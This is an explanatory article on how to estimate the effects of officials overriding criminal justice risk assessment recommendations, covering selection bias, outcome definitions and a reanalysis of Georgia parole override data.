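# Measuring what happens when officials override a risk assessment tool: borderline and cutoff designs in criminal justice

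## What is an override, and why can its effect not be read off the outcomes?

In criminal justice, a risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely that person is to commit a new offence or miss a court date. Courts and correctional agencies, especially in the United States, attach recommendations to these estimates, such as release or detention before trial, or light or close supervision. An official, such as a judge, parole board member or parole officer, usually makes the final decision. An *override* is a decision by the official that differs from the recommendation.

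An agency that uses a risk assessment tool can permit overrides freely, limit them or forbid them, so it needs to know whether they do good or harm. Researchers mostly judge overrides by *recidivism*, or new offending, which they usually measure as a new arrest within a set period. For people awaiting trial, they look at *pretrial misconduct*, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested again before the case ends. Comparing later arrests in overridden cases with those in all other cases does not show the effect of the override, because officials choose which cases to override based partly on what they expect the person to do.

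### From facts to a score, and from a score to a recommendation

Most of the tools are simple, and many only add up points on a sheet. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods. The only working example of advanced machine learning they could identify was at Pennsylvania's parole board.

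The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual* (2021) sets out one such sheet. A pretrial officer interviews people in jail after arrest, fills in eight items and reports to the court. A felony drug, theft or fraud charge adds 3 points. Current supervision (such as probation), another pending charge, a previous conviction and a history of drug abuse add 2 each. Two or more missed court dates, two or more violent convictions and unemployment add 1 each. The total runs from 0 to 14 and falls into one of six risk levels.

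A grid called the Praxis then combines the level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation. For someone facing a violent felony or firearm charge, the recommendation at a score of 4 is release under the closest supervision, with weekly meetings, and at a score of 5 it is detention. That 5 is a *cutoff*, the score at which the recommendation changes. The cutoff for detention is 9 for violent misdemeanour charges and 11 for the other charges in the grid.

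Three more tools come up often in this field, and the table lists them alongside Virginia's. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Kentucky's tool, and APPR's *How the PSA Works* covers the Public Safety Assessment, which courts in many states use. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) explains the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use.

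| Tool | Decision | Score | Cutoffs and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's VPRAI | Release before trial, and supervision | 0 to 14 | Detention from 5, 9 or 11, depending on the charge |
| Kentucky's tool of 2011 to 2013 | Bail | 0 to 24 | From June 2011, no money bail for scores up to 13; no recommendation from 14 |
| Public Safety Assessment | Conditions of release before trial | Two scales from 1 to 6, and a flag for violence | Each local system writes its own grid |
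| Post Conviction Risk Assessment | Closeness of supervision after a conviction | 0 to 18 | Higher supervision levels begin at 6, 10 and 13 |

A risk score is separate from the recommendation based on it. Kentucky had calculated scores since 1976, but its legislature did not tell judges what to do with them until June 2011. The Public Safety Assessment produces no recommendation until a local committee has written a grid that translates scores into recommendations. An official who overrides a recommendation is therefore departing from a policy, and may still accept the prediction behind it.

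Risk assessment tools have spread most widely in pretrial detention, according to Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments*. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, list risk assessment among the uses of AI in policing, courts, corrections and community supervision. Judges also see scores at sentencing, parole boards see them when considering release, and probation officers use them to decide how often to meet the people they supervise.

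### Harsh and lenient overrides

A *harsh override* is a decision stricter than the recommendation. Suppose a Virginia defendant facing a violent felony charge scores 4, so the grid recommends release. The judge learns that the defendant has a long history of alcohol abuse, which the drug item excludes, and orders detention. A *lenient override* is a decision milder than the recommendation. Suppose a second defendant on the same charge scores 5, so the grid recommends detention, but 2 of the 5 points come from a conviction twenty years ago. The judge releases the defendant under supervision. Virginia's manual lists both the drinking and the old conviction as examples of facts an officer should bring to the court's attention because the score misses them.

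Officials have this freedom partly because the law requires it. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence for which the judge had cited a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The court found no violation of due process, the right to a fair procedure, because the score had not determined the sentence and other independent factors supported it. The Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* also says that judges need not follow the tool's recommendation, and Warren and colleagues report that judges often treat recommendations as advice.

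The other reason is that officials have information the tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the recorded facts a tool uses, such as age, charges and criminal history, from what only an official who sees the person can observe, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* lists housing, health, family ties and the strength of the evidence among the things a judge may weigh alongside the score. An official who uses such information well could improve on the tool, but officials can also react to things that predict nothing, like a defendant's manner or their own tiredness.

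Agencies tend to give their own staff less discretion than judges have. Virginia's pretrial agencies must agree with the grid in at least 85% of cases. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) also says that a supervisor should approve each override and that an officer may change a person's supervision by one level at most. In the federal system, a supervising officer must approve every override.

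*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people on federal supervision. Officers had overridden the tool for 10.6% of them, nearly always to assign a higher risk level. Among those people, the new levels predicted arrests much less accurately than the original ones. The chance that a person who was later arrested ranked above one who was not fell from 0.67 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. This is strong evidence that the overrides made the forecasts less accurate, but much weaker evidence about how the overrides affected arrests, because closer supervision might prevent some of the arrests that the higher level predicted.

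### The same outcome under two decisions

S is a person's score and c is the cutoff. The tool's recommendation, R, is 1 (the stricter action) when S is at or above c, and 0 (the milder action) when S is below it. The official's decision, D, is 1 for the stricter action and 0 for the milder one. An override is any case where D differs from R. A harsh override has R = 0 and D = 1, and a lenient override has R = 1 and D = 0.

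Every person also has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1) under the stricter decision and Y(0) under the milder one. Each equals 1 if the person would be arrested again and 0 if not. The effect of the stricter decision on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because the official makes only one decision for each person. Records show Y(1) for people with D = 1 and Y(0) for people with D = 0.

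Suppose a tool recommends standard supervision for 100 people. Twenty of them have unstable housing, which the parole officer knows but the tool does not record. Under standard supervision, each of these 20 has a 70% chance of rearrest, and each of the other 80 has a 50% chance. The officer moves 15 of the 20 to strict supervision, which lowers each one's risk by 10 percentage points, to 60%.

The overridden group then has a rearrest rate of 60%. The followed group consists of the 5 remaining people with unstable housing and the 80 others, with 3.5 + 40 = 43.5 expected rearrests out of 85, or about 51%. The officer's judgement prevented one or two rearrests among the fifteen overridden people, but an analyst who compares the two rates finds 9 more rearrests per hundred in the overridden group and concludes that the officer's judgement did harm.

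The error has a definite size. Without the override the fifteen would have had a rate of 70%, against 51.2% for the people the officer left alone, and that gap of 18.8 points existed before the officer did anything. It is the *selection bias*, the part of a difference in outcomes that comes from who was chosen and not from the decision:

observed difference (+8.8) = effect of the override (−10) + selection bias (+18.8)

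The problem is that the officer used a fact the analyst does not have. Comparing only people with identical scores would not solve it, since all hundred could have the same score.

The bias can just as easily make a harmful override look helpful. In the same hundred people, the twenty might instead be people whose charge alarms the officer although their chance of rearrest is only 30%. The officer moves 15 of them to strict supervision, which raises each one's risk by 10 points, perhaps because the appointments make people lose their jobs. The overridden group then has a rearrest rate of 40% and the followed group about 49%, so the override appears to reduce rearrest by the same 9 points.

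Federal records contain a gap of this second kind. In the 2020 study by Cohen and colleagues, 15.0% of the overridden people had a new arrest within two years, against 18.9% of the whole sample. The overridden people were on average three years older and had lower scores to begin with (6.3 against 7.4), so their rate was likely to be lower whatever the officers did. The gap therefore does not show that strict supervision reduced arrests, even though nearly all the overrides were upward.

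Even a comparison within one risk category does not reveal an override's effect. Cohen and colleagues (2016) followed low-risk people whom officers had moved to the highest level of supervision. These people had about three contacts a month with their officers, compared with about one for other low-risk people. Within a year, 4.2% of the first group and 4.0% of the second had a new arrest. The rates could be nearly equal because the officers had chosen people no more dangerous than the rest and the extra contacts achieved nothing, or because these people were more dangerous and the extra contacts reduced their offending.

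The 2020 study favours misjudged risk over effective supervision as the explanation because the overall arrest rate of the overridden people is 15.0% under both the old and the new risk levels. This argument fails because both figures count the same arrests of the same people, so they would match whatever effect supervision had.

A person in jail has almost no opportunity to miss court or commit an offence outside, so an override from release to detention looks like a success nearly every time. McKay points out that an official's mistake shows only after a lenient decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as the *selective label* problem, meaning that researchers can see how released people behaved but not how detained people would have behaved if released.

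### How overrides arise in practice

The direction of the bias depends on why officials depart from the tool. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) gives the fullest account of their reasons. It draws on visits to eight jurisdictions and interviews with 74 people working in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia. Most interviewees were pretrial officers or their supervisors. These officers only advise the court, so their overrides come before the judge's, but their motives are still instructive.

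Some officers acted on knowledge that was not included in the score. One described a homeless defendant who used heroin daily and had no job, friends or family. She would recommend jail against the tool's recommendation because she expected the person to end up back in custody or dead. If she is right about such people, they resemble the group with unstable housing, and harsh overrides will look worse than they are. But she was partly concerned about self-harm, and a study that measures arrests and missed court dates would not count a prevented overdose as a benefit of her override. Another officer might recommend release with drug counselling in a similar case.

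Other motives had little to do with the defendant's risk. One officer never recommended bond for people facing child sex charges, who often have no record, because of "the optics of the charge". Another did the same in rape cases for fear of blame and preferred to "let the judge override me". Defendants picked this way may well be safer than average, and if so, harsh overrides will look better than they are. There may be a third pattern in the federal data, where officers sometimes justified an override by citing electronic monitoring or unpaid financial penalties. Cohen and colleagues, in the 2016 article, interpreted these reasons as signs of extra workload rather than extra danger. One agency's overrides can mix all of these motives, and the resulting biases may not cancel out.

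Riley's interviews also show that official records miss many overrides. A formal override in Virginia leaves a written reason in the case file. But officers who wanted to stay under the state's 15% limit could leave the recommendation unchanged and write a discouraging note to the court. Elsewhere, a manager without any formal power to override attached narratives to the judges' paperwork. One officer said that when a defendant was "on the cusp" between two recommendations, he would change the answers on employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes he kept the new answers. In the notation above, he altered S, and with it R. If the judge then follows the altered recommendation, the file shows D equal to R and no override.

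Better records would reduce selection bias, but no file captures everything an official noticed. To remove the bias, researchers need something other than the official's judgement to determine who is in each group. Under *random assignment*, a lottery determines who receives which treatment, so the groups differ only by chance. In a *natural experiment*, similar people receive different treatment because of a rule or accident that researchers did not arrange and that is unrelated to how those people would have behaved.

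## Which effect of an override do we want to know?

"Do overrides work?" is too vague a question to answer with a natural experiment. An agency might want to know how overrides affected the people who received them, or whether it should permit overrides at all. It might also want to know whether its officials judge risk better than the tool does, or whether showing them a recommendation changes anything. Each of these questions has its own formula, so the right answer to one can be wrong for another.

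### The effect on the people overridden

Suppose a tool recommends standard supervision for 800 of an agency's 1,000 parolees and strict supervision for the other 200. Officers move 100 of the 800 up to strict supervision. Under standard supervision 60 of these 100 would have had a new arrest, and under strict supervision 50 do. The effect of the harsh overrides is a fall of 10 percentage points:

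E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = 0, D = 1] = 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10

E stands for an average, and the conditions after the bar restrict it to the 100 people who received harsh overrides. If officers picked the parolees who respond best to strict supervision, it would have a smaller average effect on the other 700.

The officers also move 50 of the 200 down to standard supervision. Here the override changes the decision from strict to standard, so the two potential outcomes swap places. If 20 of the 50 would have had a new arrest under strict supervision and 23 do under standard supervision, the effect of the lenient overrides is a rise of 6 points:

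E[Y(0) − Y(1) | R = 1, D = 0] = 0.46 − 0.40 = +0.06

Pooling all 150 overrides would show a fall of about 5 points, which is true of neither group. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of upward and downward overrides, which varies from place to place. Federal probation officers override almost entirely upward. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge who saw the recommendation was milder in 17.1% of cases and stricter in 7.4%.

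The same estimated effect can also have different policy implications for harsh and lenient overrides. If an override has no effect on arrests, it wastes an officer's time when it is harsh and saves time when it is lenient. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia, estimates the effects of harsh and lenient overrides separately and counts a lenient override that leaves arrests unchanged as a saving.

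### Permitting overrides at all

An agency that is deciding whether to bind its officers to the tool needs an average over everyone, including the people whose recommendations the officers followed:

E[Y(D) − Y(R)]

Y(D) is the outcome under the official's decision and Y(R) is the outcome under the tool's recommendation. The two are identical wherever the official followed the tool, so only overrides contribute to the average difference between them. In the example, harsh overrides prevent 10 arrests and lenient ones add 3. Permitting overrides therefore prevents a net 7 arrests among 1,000 people, which lowers the arrest rate by 0.7 percentage points.

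Louisiana partly binds its officials to the risk score. According to Route Fifty (2025), a news site about state and local government, it is the only state that uses a risk score alone to bar prisoners from parole. The parole board can no longer make lenient overrides for those prisoners, so the rule's effect depends on how the people the board would otherwise have released would have behaved on parole.

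The formula assumes that nothing else changes when an agency forbids overrides. Cohen and colleagues (2020) warn that officers might respond by manipulating scores, or by watching low-risk people more closely than the assigned level requires. In the example, a ban would also free officers' time for other parolees, because 200 people would be under strict supervision instead of the 250 with overrides.

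Arrests are also only part of what an agency should care about, since detaining everyone would minimise them. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error in bail decisions: releasing someone who then misbehaves, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Their total is

P(Y(0) = 1, D = 0) + ℓ × P(Y(0) = 0, D = 1)

where P is a probability and ℓ is the weight on an unnecessary restriction. Data cannot supply ℓ, and two people who agree on every fact may disagree about overrides because they choose different weights.

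### Judging risk better than the tool

The 7 prevented arrests do not prove that the officers are good judges of risk. The officers put 50 more people under strict supervision than the tool recommended, and the agency might have prevented as many arrests by lowering the cutoff until the tool also selected 250 people. A fair test of judgement has to compare the officers with the tool when both make the same number of strict decisions.

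Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or have a new arrest. If the judge had instead released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, 10 would have done so. The judge's rate is 15% and the tool's is 12.5%, so the tool ranks these defendants better. In symbols, the comparison is

E[Y(0) | D = 0] − E[Y(0) | S < k]

where the analyst sets k so that the tool releases as many people as the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compare bail judges with a tool in this way, so that a judge who merely prefers to release more people does not look less skilled.

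Ranking people accurately by risk helps only if the stricter decision works on risky people. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish choosing people by their risk without an intervention from choosing them by how much the intervention would help. Suppose one parolee has an 80% chance of a new arrest under any supervision, while another has a 40% chance, which strict supervision would cut to 20%. An official who ranks risk perfectly would choose the first parolee for strict supervision, which would not reduce that parolee's chance of arrest.

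Before trial, the two approaches are nearly the same. A jailed defendant can hardly miss court or offend outside, so Y(1) is close to 0 and the effect of detention is close to −Y(0). Detention therefore prevents the most pretrial misconduct among the riskiest defendants. This reasoning doesn't hold for parole and probation, where people can offend under any level of supervision.

### Showing a recommendation

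A court that is thinking of buying a tool wants to know what will change when judges see its output:

E[Y(D_shown) − Y(D_hidden)]

D_shown is the decision an official makes after seeing the recommendation, and D_hidden is the decision the same official would make without it. Suppose a judge would detain 30 of 100 defendants without the tool. After seeing its recommendations, she releases 5 of those 30 and changes nothing else. If one of the 5 misses court, the effect of showing her the recommendations is one more failure per 100 defendants.

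The judge may still override 20 of the recommendations. If she would have made the same 20 decisions without the tool, those overrides add nothing to the tool's effect on her decisions, although they could matter a great deal to the defendants. A trial that randomly shows or withholds a score, as the one in Dane County did, estimates the effect of giving the judge that information. It does not establish whether she was right to depart from the score.

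### Overrides in federal supervision

In the 2020 study by Cohen and colleagues, officers overrode the tool for about one person in ten. Only about 250 of the 27,480 overrides were downward, so the study provides very little evidence about lenient overrides.

Nearly half of the overrides (12,321) came from a policy that let officers raise the level of people convicted of sex offences. Officers placed 93% of this group at the highest level. People with a sexual offence made up 3.1% of the sample but 26.3% of those overridden, which implies that officers overrode the tool for about nine in ten people with such an offence. The federal system has since changed the policy.

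Another 13,228 overrides were discretionary, and most raised the level by one step. Officers most often cited substance abuse (25.1%) and mental health problems (14.2%). More than half of the reasons concerned things the tool already measures, such as drug use and criminal history, so officers may have counted the same facts twice. The remaining 1,931 overrides fell under policies on mental illness, persistent violence and young people with serious records.

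Cohen and colleagues then sorted the overridden people by their original level and by their new one, and compared the share in each level who were rearrested within two years.

| Risk level | Share arrested, by original level | Share arrested, by new level | People at this level before the override | People at this level after the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
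| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

The original levels separate people well by risk, except for the 33 people at the highest level, but the new levels do not distinguish moderate from high risk at all. Most of this loss came from the sex-offence policy, under which the chance of ranking a person with a later arrest above a person without one fell from 0.66 to 0.51. An agency loses its ranking of a group when it gives nearly everyone in the group the same level. For discretionary overrides, which better reflect officers' individual judgement, the chance fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

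Canadian studies found similar results. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that officials in Ontario overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases. Of those overrides, 94.1% raised the risk level, and the new levels were generally less accurate predictors than the original ones. Cohen and colleagues also cite a Canadian study by Guay and Parent in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and accuracy also fell.

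Cohen and colleagues also matched 25,180 overridden people with an equal number of others who had similar scores, ages and backgrounds and lived in the same federal district. The overridden people's odds of a new arrest were less than half those of the others (an odds ratio of 0.43). But the calculation held the final supervision level constant. At the highest level, it therefore compared people whom officers had moved there with people placed there because of their high scores. We would expect lower odds in the first group even if the overrides had no effect, so the comparison does not estimate E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = 0, D = 1].

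### Why accuracy does not reveal the effect

The more basic obstacle is that a successful override can look like a bad prediction. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe preventable, risky and safe cases. The table shows these categories for parolees whom an officer moves up to strict supervision, and adds a fourth for people whom strict supervision would push into offending.

| Kind of case | New arrest under standard supervision? | New arrest under strict supervision? | What the override did | How the higher risk level looks afterwards |
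|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable | Yes | No | Prevented an arrest | False alarm |
| Risky | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Correct |
| Safe | No | No | Nothing | False alarm |
| Provoked | No | Yes | Caused an arrest | Correct |

An officer who upgraded only preventable cases would prevent an arrest every time but have the worst possible record as a forecaster, since none of the people upgraded would be arrested. If the officer upgraded only provoked cases, every upgrade would cause an arrest and the forecasts would look excellent. The average effect on arrests among the overridden people is the share of provoked cases minus the share of preventable ones. Neither share can be calculated from arrest records, because preventable cases look the same as safe ones in the records, and provoked cases look the same as risky ones.

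The fall in accuracy in the federal data may therefore mean that officers upgraded many safe people or many preventable cases. The first explanation is plausible for the sex-offence policy, which hardly distinguished between individuals, but the accuracy figures cannot establish it.

Medical researchers have described the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives the example of a hospital that uses predicted survival to decide which cancer patients receive a therapy. The hospital withholds the therapy from patients who would have benefited, and they do worse. The model still appears accurate because it predicted poor survival for them. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) found that a model's accuracy on past records can be used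 to estimate how many bad outcomes it would prevent, but only under strong assumptions.

The tool's scores have a related weakness. Developers build a tool from records of people whom officials were already treating, so it estimates what *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls the risk "under current care". One hospital model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had been treating them intensively. Sending such patients home because of the low score could have killed some of them. If probation officers have long watched a certain group closely, its low arrest rate may likewise depend on that supervision. Bushway and Smith (2007), in *Sentencing Using Statistical Treatment Rules*, had already argued that researchers seriously misread the evidence on how predictable offending is, and so misjudged the value of punishing people according to predicted risk.

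### Missing outcomes and imperfect arrests

Before trial, the missing information affects harsh and lenient overrides differently. Suppose a judge releases 50 defendants whom the tool would have detained, and 10 of them miss court or have a new arrest. Almost none of them could have done either in jail, so the lenient overrides raised pretrial misconduct by about 20 percentage points. A lenient override can never look beneficial by this measure, because the measure leaves out the harms of detention that the defendant avoids.

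For harsh overrides, we cannot observe the crucial outcome, which is how the detained people would have behaved if released. If a judge detains 100 defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, then without further assumptions, detention might have prevented misconduct by anywhere from none to all 100 of them.

Cash bail is not the same as detention. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that some defendants in Dane County pay and leave jail, so Y(1) under a bail decision can be well above zero. It can also rise when researchers follow people beyond the trial, since those who were in jail can then offend again. Ben-Michael and colleagues also note that some defendants whom the judge releases without a deposit stay in jail because another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

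Researchers can observe every parolee's outcome, but only under the supervision level that the officer assigned. Assamidanov and Powell know whether each Georgia parolee had a new arrest within three years. For someone whom an officer moved to a higher level, that arrest record is Y(1), and Y(0) is unobserved, as it is for a jailed defendant. Researchers also cannot assume that Y(1) is near zero.

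Even the visible outcome is an imperfect measure, because police and parole officers do not discover every offence. Liu and colleagues point out that arrests also reflect how people report crime and where police look for it. Suppose that under standard supervision 50 of 100 parolees offend and 40% of the offenders are caught, which gives 20 arrests. Under strict supervision only 40 offend, but home visits and drug tests raise the share caught to 60%, which gives 24 arrests. Arrests have risen by a fifth even though offending has fallen by a fifth. With this fall in offending, arrests rise whenever strict supervision increases the share caught by more than a quarter (here, from 40% to above 50%).

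Cohen and colleagues exclude arrests for technical violations (breaches of supervision rules, such as a missed appointment). This removes some of the arrests that come from closer watching, but an officer who finds drugs during a home visit can still cause an arrest for a new offence. Strict supervision can also make new arrests misleadingly low. If it uncovers broken rules and a parole board returns the person to prison, new arrests may fall simply because that person is locked up. Liu and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with several outcomes and checking whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions about how arrests relate to offending. For parole, returns to prison are an obvious outcome to add.

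## What does a comparison of borderline cases show?

A *borderline comparison* compares cases where officials overrode the tool with cases where they followed it, using only people whose scores lie next to a cutoff. People with neighbouring scores carry similar risk, and the restriction leaves out the agency's safest and most dangerous cases. Assamidanov and Powell compared parolees in Georgia and concluded that harsh overrides reduce recidivism while lenient ones leave it unchanged. Their published figures imply a smaller difference for harsh overrides than most of their estimates show. That difference could also come from the kind of people officers chose for harsh overrides, even if supervision itself had no effect.

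### The Georgia study

Georgia gives each parolee a risk score from 1 to 10 to guide the choice of supervision level. In *Developing and Implementing Automated Risk Assessments in Parole*, Meredith, Speir and Johnson (2007) describe how they developed the scoring method from the records of more than 6,000 parolees. The recommended level is standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision, the strictest level, for 9 and 10.

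Assamidanov and Powell studied people who left Georgia's prisons on parole between 2013 and 2015. From 16,140 cases, they kept a borderline group of 8,352 with scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9. They measured whether each person was arrested for a new felony or misdemeanour within three years of starting supervision, and 61% of the group were. Officers followed the tool in 6,157 of these cases, and made 941 harsh overrides and 1,254 lenient ones.

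One of the paper's tables swaps the override counts, listing 1,254 harsh and 941 lenient. The averages in the same table show the mistake. The whole group averaged 1.84 earlier drug arrests, and the averages for the three subgroups combine to give that figure only if there were 941 harsh overrides. With 1,254, the overall average would be 1.81.

The main regression is

Arrest = γ0 + γ1 Override + γ2 (Override × Harsh) + γ3 (Override × Lenient) + γ4 Threshold + γ5 X + error

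Arrest is 1 for a person with a new arrest and 0 otherwise. Override, Harsh and Lenient are also 1 or 0, Threshold is the person's position at the cutoff, and X is a list of other characteristics. The equation as written has no unique solution because every override is either harsh or lenient, so Override always equals Harsh plus Lenient. For example, a difference of −7 points for harsh overrides and +1 for lenient ones fits both (γ1 = 0, γ2 = −7, γ3 = +1) and (γ1 = −3, γ2 = −4, γ3 = +4). Statistical software normally drops one of the terms in this situation. The published results list only a harsh and a lenient estimate, so the software presumably dropped Override, which would make each estimate a difference from cases in which officials followed the tool.

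Assamidanov and Powell estimated the equation five times, adding controls at each step. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Controls | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.4 (1.3) | +1.5 (1.2) |
| Demographics | −8.0 (1.3) | +1.1 (1.2) |
| Also criminal history | −6.0 (1.3) | −0.5 (1.2) |
| Also conditions of supervision | −6.6 (1.4) | −1.0 (1.2) |
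| Also supervision activities | −5.2 (1.4) | −1.1 (1.1) |

All five harsh estimates are statistically significant, and none of the lenient ones are. The authors accept that officers did not choose cases at random but argue that this strengthens their finding. Officers impose strict supervision on people they consider likely to reoffend, so the harsh group should have had more arrests than the followed group. It had fewer, so the authors reason that the true reduction must be larger than estimated. They also conclude that officers can relax supervision without causing more crime.

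### Similar scores, different people

For a harsh override at a score s, the comparison gives the right answer if

E[Y(0) | S = s, D = 1] = E[Y(0) | S = s, D = 0]

The comparison assumes that the people officers moved up would have had the same arrest rate under the milder level as the people officers left at that level. The regression relaxes this assumption slightly, because the two groups only need to match after adjusting for the recorded characteristics.

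Being near a cutoff does not make this assumption true. In the earlier example of a hundred parolees, an officer moved up 15 of the 20 people with unstable housing. Suppose all hundred score 5 and another hundred people exactly like them score 6. The two groups match perfectly across the cutoff, but the comparison of overridden and followed cases at score 5 is as biased as before.

Assamidanov and Powell compared people just above the cutoffs with those just below on 14 characteristics, including sex, race and various kinds of earlier arrest and conviction, and found no significant differences. But they left out several facts that go into the score, such as age, years in prison and the number of felony arrests. More importantly, similarity across a cutoff supports a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares everyone just above with everyone just below, whichever decision each received.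 It doesn't show that officers chose at random among people with the same score.

A separate test compared people for whom officials overrode the tool with people for whom they followed it. Harsh overrides were more common for men, for people in prison for drug offences or non-sexual violence, and for people with earlier convictions for violence. They were less common for people with earlier property convictions or a high school diploma. Lenient overrides were more common for people whose parole had been revoked before. The authors had written beforehand that significant results would indicate an imbalance, and they later described the pattern as "a discernible selection bias".

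The borderline group is also very broad, covering four of the ten possible scores and 52% of the cases. Officers made harsh overrides in 11.3% of the borderline cases and 11.7% of the others. If overrides near a cutoff were mostly close calls, harsh ones should be much more common there than elsewhere. Officers' reasons for moving people up therefore seem to have had little to do with how close the score was to a cutoff. Restricting the sample to borderline cases also doesn't change the result much, because the harsh group's arrest rate was 7 points below the followed group's in the full sample as well.

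Assamidanov and Powell also cite the random assignment of parole officers to parolees. They do not describe any lottery, and none of their regressions includes information about which officer handled a case. According to the Georgia Department of Community Supervision's page *Felony Supervision*, the agency can assign cases by where people live, so any random assignment would probably have to happen within a local office.

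Even perfectly random assignment of people to officers would not fix this comparison. It would make officers' caseloads similar, but each officer would still choose whom to move up within their own caseload. A researcher could use random assignment in a different design, which compares the entire caseloads of officers who override often with those of officers who rarely do.

### Rules that look like overrides

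A mismatch between score and supervision level can result from policy rather than an officer's judgement. *Assessing the Influence of Home Visit Themes and Temporal Ordering* (Meredith, 2016) describes rules that Georgia's parole officers had to follow whatever a person's score. People serving sentences for violent or sexual offences had to be under high or specialized supervision, and those with egregious or high-profile offences had to be under specialized supervision. A person with a violent offence and a score of 5 would appear in the data as a harsh override even if the officer had no choice.

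The makeup of the harsh group fits this explanation. Harsh overrides were more common for people with a set of parole conditions that Assamidanov and Powell describe as no contact with the victim, electronic monitoring or restitution. In the US National Institute of Justice's codebook for the public Georgia data, the single variable for these conditions also covers registration or treatment as a sex offender. The Georgia Parole Board's *Sex Offender Supervision* describes sex offenders as the most closely supervised people the board releases, usually with electronic monitoring throughout their parole. In the federal system, a policy on sex offences produced nearly half of all overrides.

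If officers applied the Georgia policy fully, nobody with a violent or sexual offence stayed under standard supervision. The analysis at score 5 would then compare violent and sexual offenders under strict supervision with property and drug offenders under standard supervision. No statistical adjustment could separate the effect of the offence from the effect of the supervision, because there would be no violent or sexual offenders under standard supervision. The study may therefore measure the effect of a statewide rule more than the value of officers' discretion.

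The levels of supervision also differ less than their names suggest. Meredith reports that high and specialized supervision both required at least two meetings a month outside the office, including at least one at the parolee's home. Standard supervision required one meeting every 90 days. Moving someone from standard to high therefore raised the minimum from one meeting to about six every three months, while moving someone from high to specialized did not raise it. Researchers who joined officers on 383 home visits to high-risk parolees found that a visit typically took less than eight minutes.

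Specialized supervision may still have been more intensive in other ways. In *AI R&D to Support Community Supervision*, Lattimore and Inkpen (2024) write that specialized caseloads in Georgia are for people who need extra supervision, such as sex offenders. The National Institute of Justice reports that officers outside these caseloads supervise an average of 123 people, while specialized officers supervise at most 50, so a specialized officer would have had more time for each person.

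### Reworking the published rates

Assamidanov and Powell publish the arrest rate for each recommended level and type of decision, which allows a closer comparison than their regression. The last two columns show the difference from followed cases in percentage points. The bottom row combines the levels and uses unrounded rates.

| Recommended level | Followed | Harsh override | Lenient override | Harsh difference | Lenient difference |
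|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (score 5) | 54.5% of 1,771 | 51.8% of 371 | none possible | −2.7 | none |
| High (scores 6 and 8) | 63.3% of 2,979 | 56.3% of 570 | 62.4% of 943 | −7.0 | −0.9 |
| Specialized (score 9) | 68.1% of 1,407 | none possible | 66.6% of 311 | none | −1.5 |
| All levels together | 61.9% of 6,157 | 54.5% of 941 | 63.4% of 1,254 | −7.3 | +1.6 |

The combined differences nearly equal the first estimates in the regression (−7.4 and +1.5). That regression therefore compared harsh overrides with all the followed cases, including people at score 9, the riskiest group, who could not receive a harsh override because officers could not move them any higher. Likewise, it compared lenient overrides with a followed group that included people at score 5, the safest group, who could not receive a lenient one.

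A fairer figure compares people with the same recommended level and then averages the differences according to where the overrides occurred:

Harsh: (371 × −2.7 + 570 × −7.0) / 941 = −5.3

Lenient: (943 × −0.9 + 311 × −1.5) / 1,254 = −1.0

About 2 of the 7.3 points for harsh overrides thus come from mixing the levels. Without that mixing, the small increase in arrests for lenient overrides becomes a small decrease. The remaining difference for harsh overrides is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8.8 to −1.8 points. That interval is wider than the published standard errors would suggest, because with 941 harsh overrides the standard error of the combined difference should be about 1.7 points, not the reported 1.3. Some rates also differ between the draft's text and its table. For harsh overrides at the high level, for example, the text gives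 57.4% and the table gives 56.3%.

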